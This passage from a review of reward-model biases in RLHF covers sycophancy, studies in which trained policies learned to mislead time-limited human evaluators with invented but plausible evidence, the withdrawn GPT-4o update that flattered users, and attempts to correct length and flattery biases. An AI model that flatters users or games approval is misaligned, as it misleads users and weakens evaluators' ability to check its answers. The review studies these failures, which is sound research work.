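No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and being truthful also helped. The formula estimates each feature's effect with the other 22 held constant, but it can't account for anything GPT-4 wasn't asked to label.

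A small reward advantage can make a behavior more common during training. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher than correcting ones. The policy would agree 41% of the time with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 and 54% with β = 0.5, according to the exact solution for a KL-penalized policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured such gaps in public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for a significant share of the prompts containing a misconception.

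When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models on questions where each model had given the correct answer its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model scored that suggestion highest.

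| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A model that ignored wrong suggestions would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The DeBERTa result is probably not sycophancy, because the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% when the user suggested the right answer. Any extra text in the prompt may disrupt its scoring. Adding an irrelevant sentence as a control would show how much of the first column comes from agreement with the user.

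Later work has weakened the claim that annotators are the main cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed the Anthropic comparisons and two other datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models. Much of it was already present after pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training often added little or nothing. Commercial developers may use very different data, so these results don't rule out a larger effect in their models.

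### Do wrong answers become harder to detect?

If annotators reward answers that look correct, training could make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Training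 for this task rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code, and used no learned reward model.

The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
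|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as much time as before, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors after training. Before training, the policy often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments more consistent.

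A policy trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The time limits were short, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. The result also doesn't show that the policy aimed to deceive, because training could produce the same result just by making persuasive arguments more common.

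### Two deployed systems

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI believed that a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Thumbs ratings differ from rankings. An annotator usually compares several answers to a stranger's prompt under written instructions, while a user chooses whether to rate a single answer to their own message. A user who is wrong about something may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

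The update had done well in OpenAI's offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on approval. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, so the case doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the thumbs reward, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

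The same month, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model's high score in public voting on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and said that style and tone had been an important factor. The released version later ranked far lower.

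*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if all the variants are equally good. If chance moves each measured score by about 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which versions people prefer.

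The gap between the two Maverick versions shows that a developer can win many more votes with a model it doesn't release. Meta didn't publish how the versions differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from style. The gap also doesn't show a flaw in a reward model, because a developer who picks the variant with the most votes is optimizing human choices directly. This would exploit voters' weaknesses even if there were no error in fitting a reward model.

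### Corrections

The most direct way to correct for length is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues had more success by adding pairs in which an answer to the given prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The trained policy's answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated judges rated them about as highly.

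Another option is to give each quality its own score. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discard the length score before training the policy. They report that this nearly eliminates the correlation between reward and length. Length is easy to separate because a program can count it. Human ratings of accuracy and relevance would be harder to separate. Hosking and colleagues found that people shown an answer to the wrong prompt marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although the mismatch did not affect whether its statements were true.

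Fein and colleagues correct a reward model that has already been trained. They compare its internal activity on answers with and without a feature, such as a hedge, and take the average difference as the direction that represents that feature. Removing this direction before the final layer reduced biases related to length and hedging, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because any change that reduced agreement with users' wrong answers also reduced agreement with their right ones or had other drawbacks.

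Retraining on counterexamples has a similar limit. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that rank a good answer above a worse one rewritten to contain an unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because they improved on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had favored these two features no more than people did, so the new pairs made them favor the features too little.

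Better annotators would address the cause of the problem, but giving them more time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues trained their first reward model on judgments made without a time limit, and the policy still became more misleading. Those judgments came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which the judges couldn't read the passage. They were right 88% of the time when two language models debated the answers for them, and 60% of the time without help.

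In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had a language model write critiques of code for human reviewers. The critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Neither project trained a reward model on the assisted judgments, so they don't show whether a policy trained with such a reward model would mislead people less.

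Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

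Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the measured rate of sycophancy didn't change. Without the penalty, training didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy either, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The researchers argue that hedges make answers longer and lower the reward model's score, so a policy trained to be brief drops them first. That fits the rise in confidence but doesn't fully explain why the policy gave more wrong answers.

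Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect such a trade, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. A corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and give another a new bias, while its scores on the test set are the same in both cases.

Pooling answers to many prompts can make a correction for length bias look more effective than it is. When Lamparth and colleagues tested a correction by Huang and colleagues this way, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, the correction left all four of the newer reward models favoring short answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

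Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a trade of this kind. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then checking the answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
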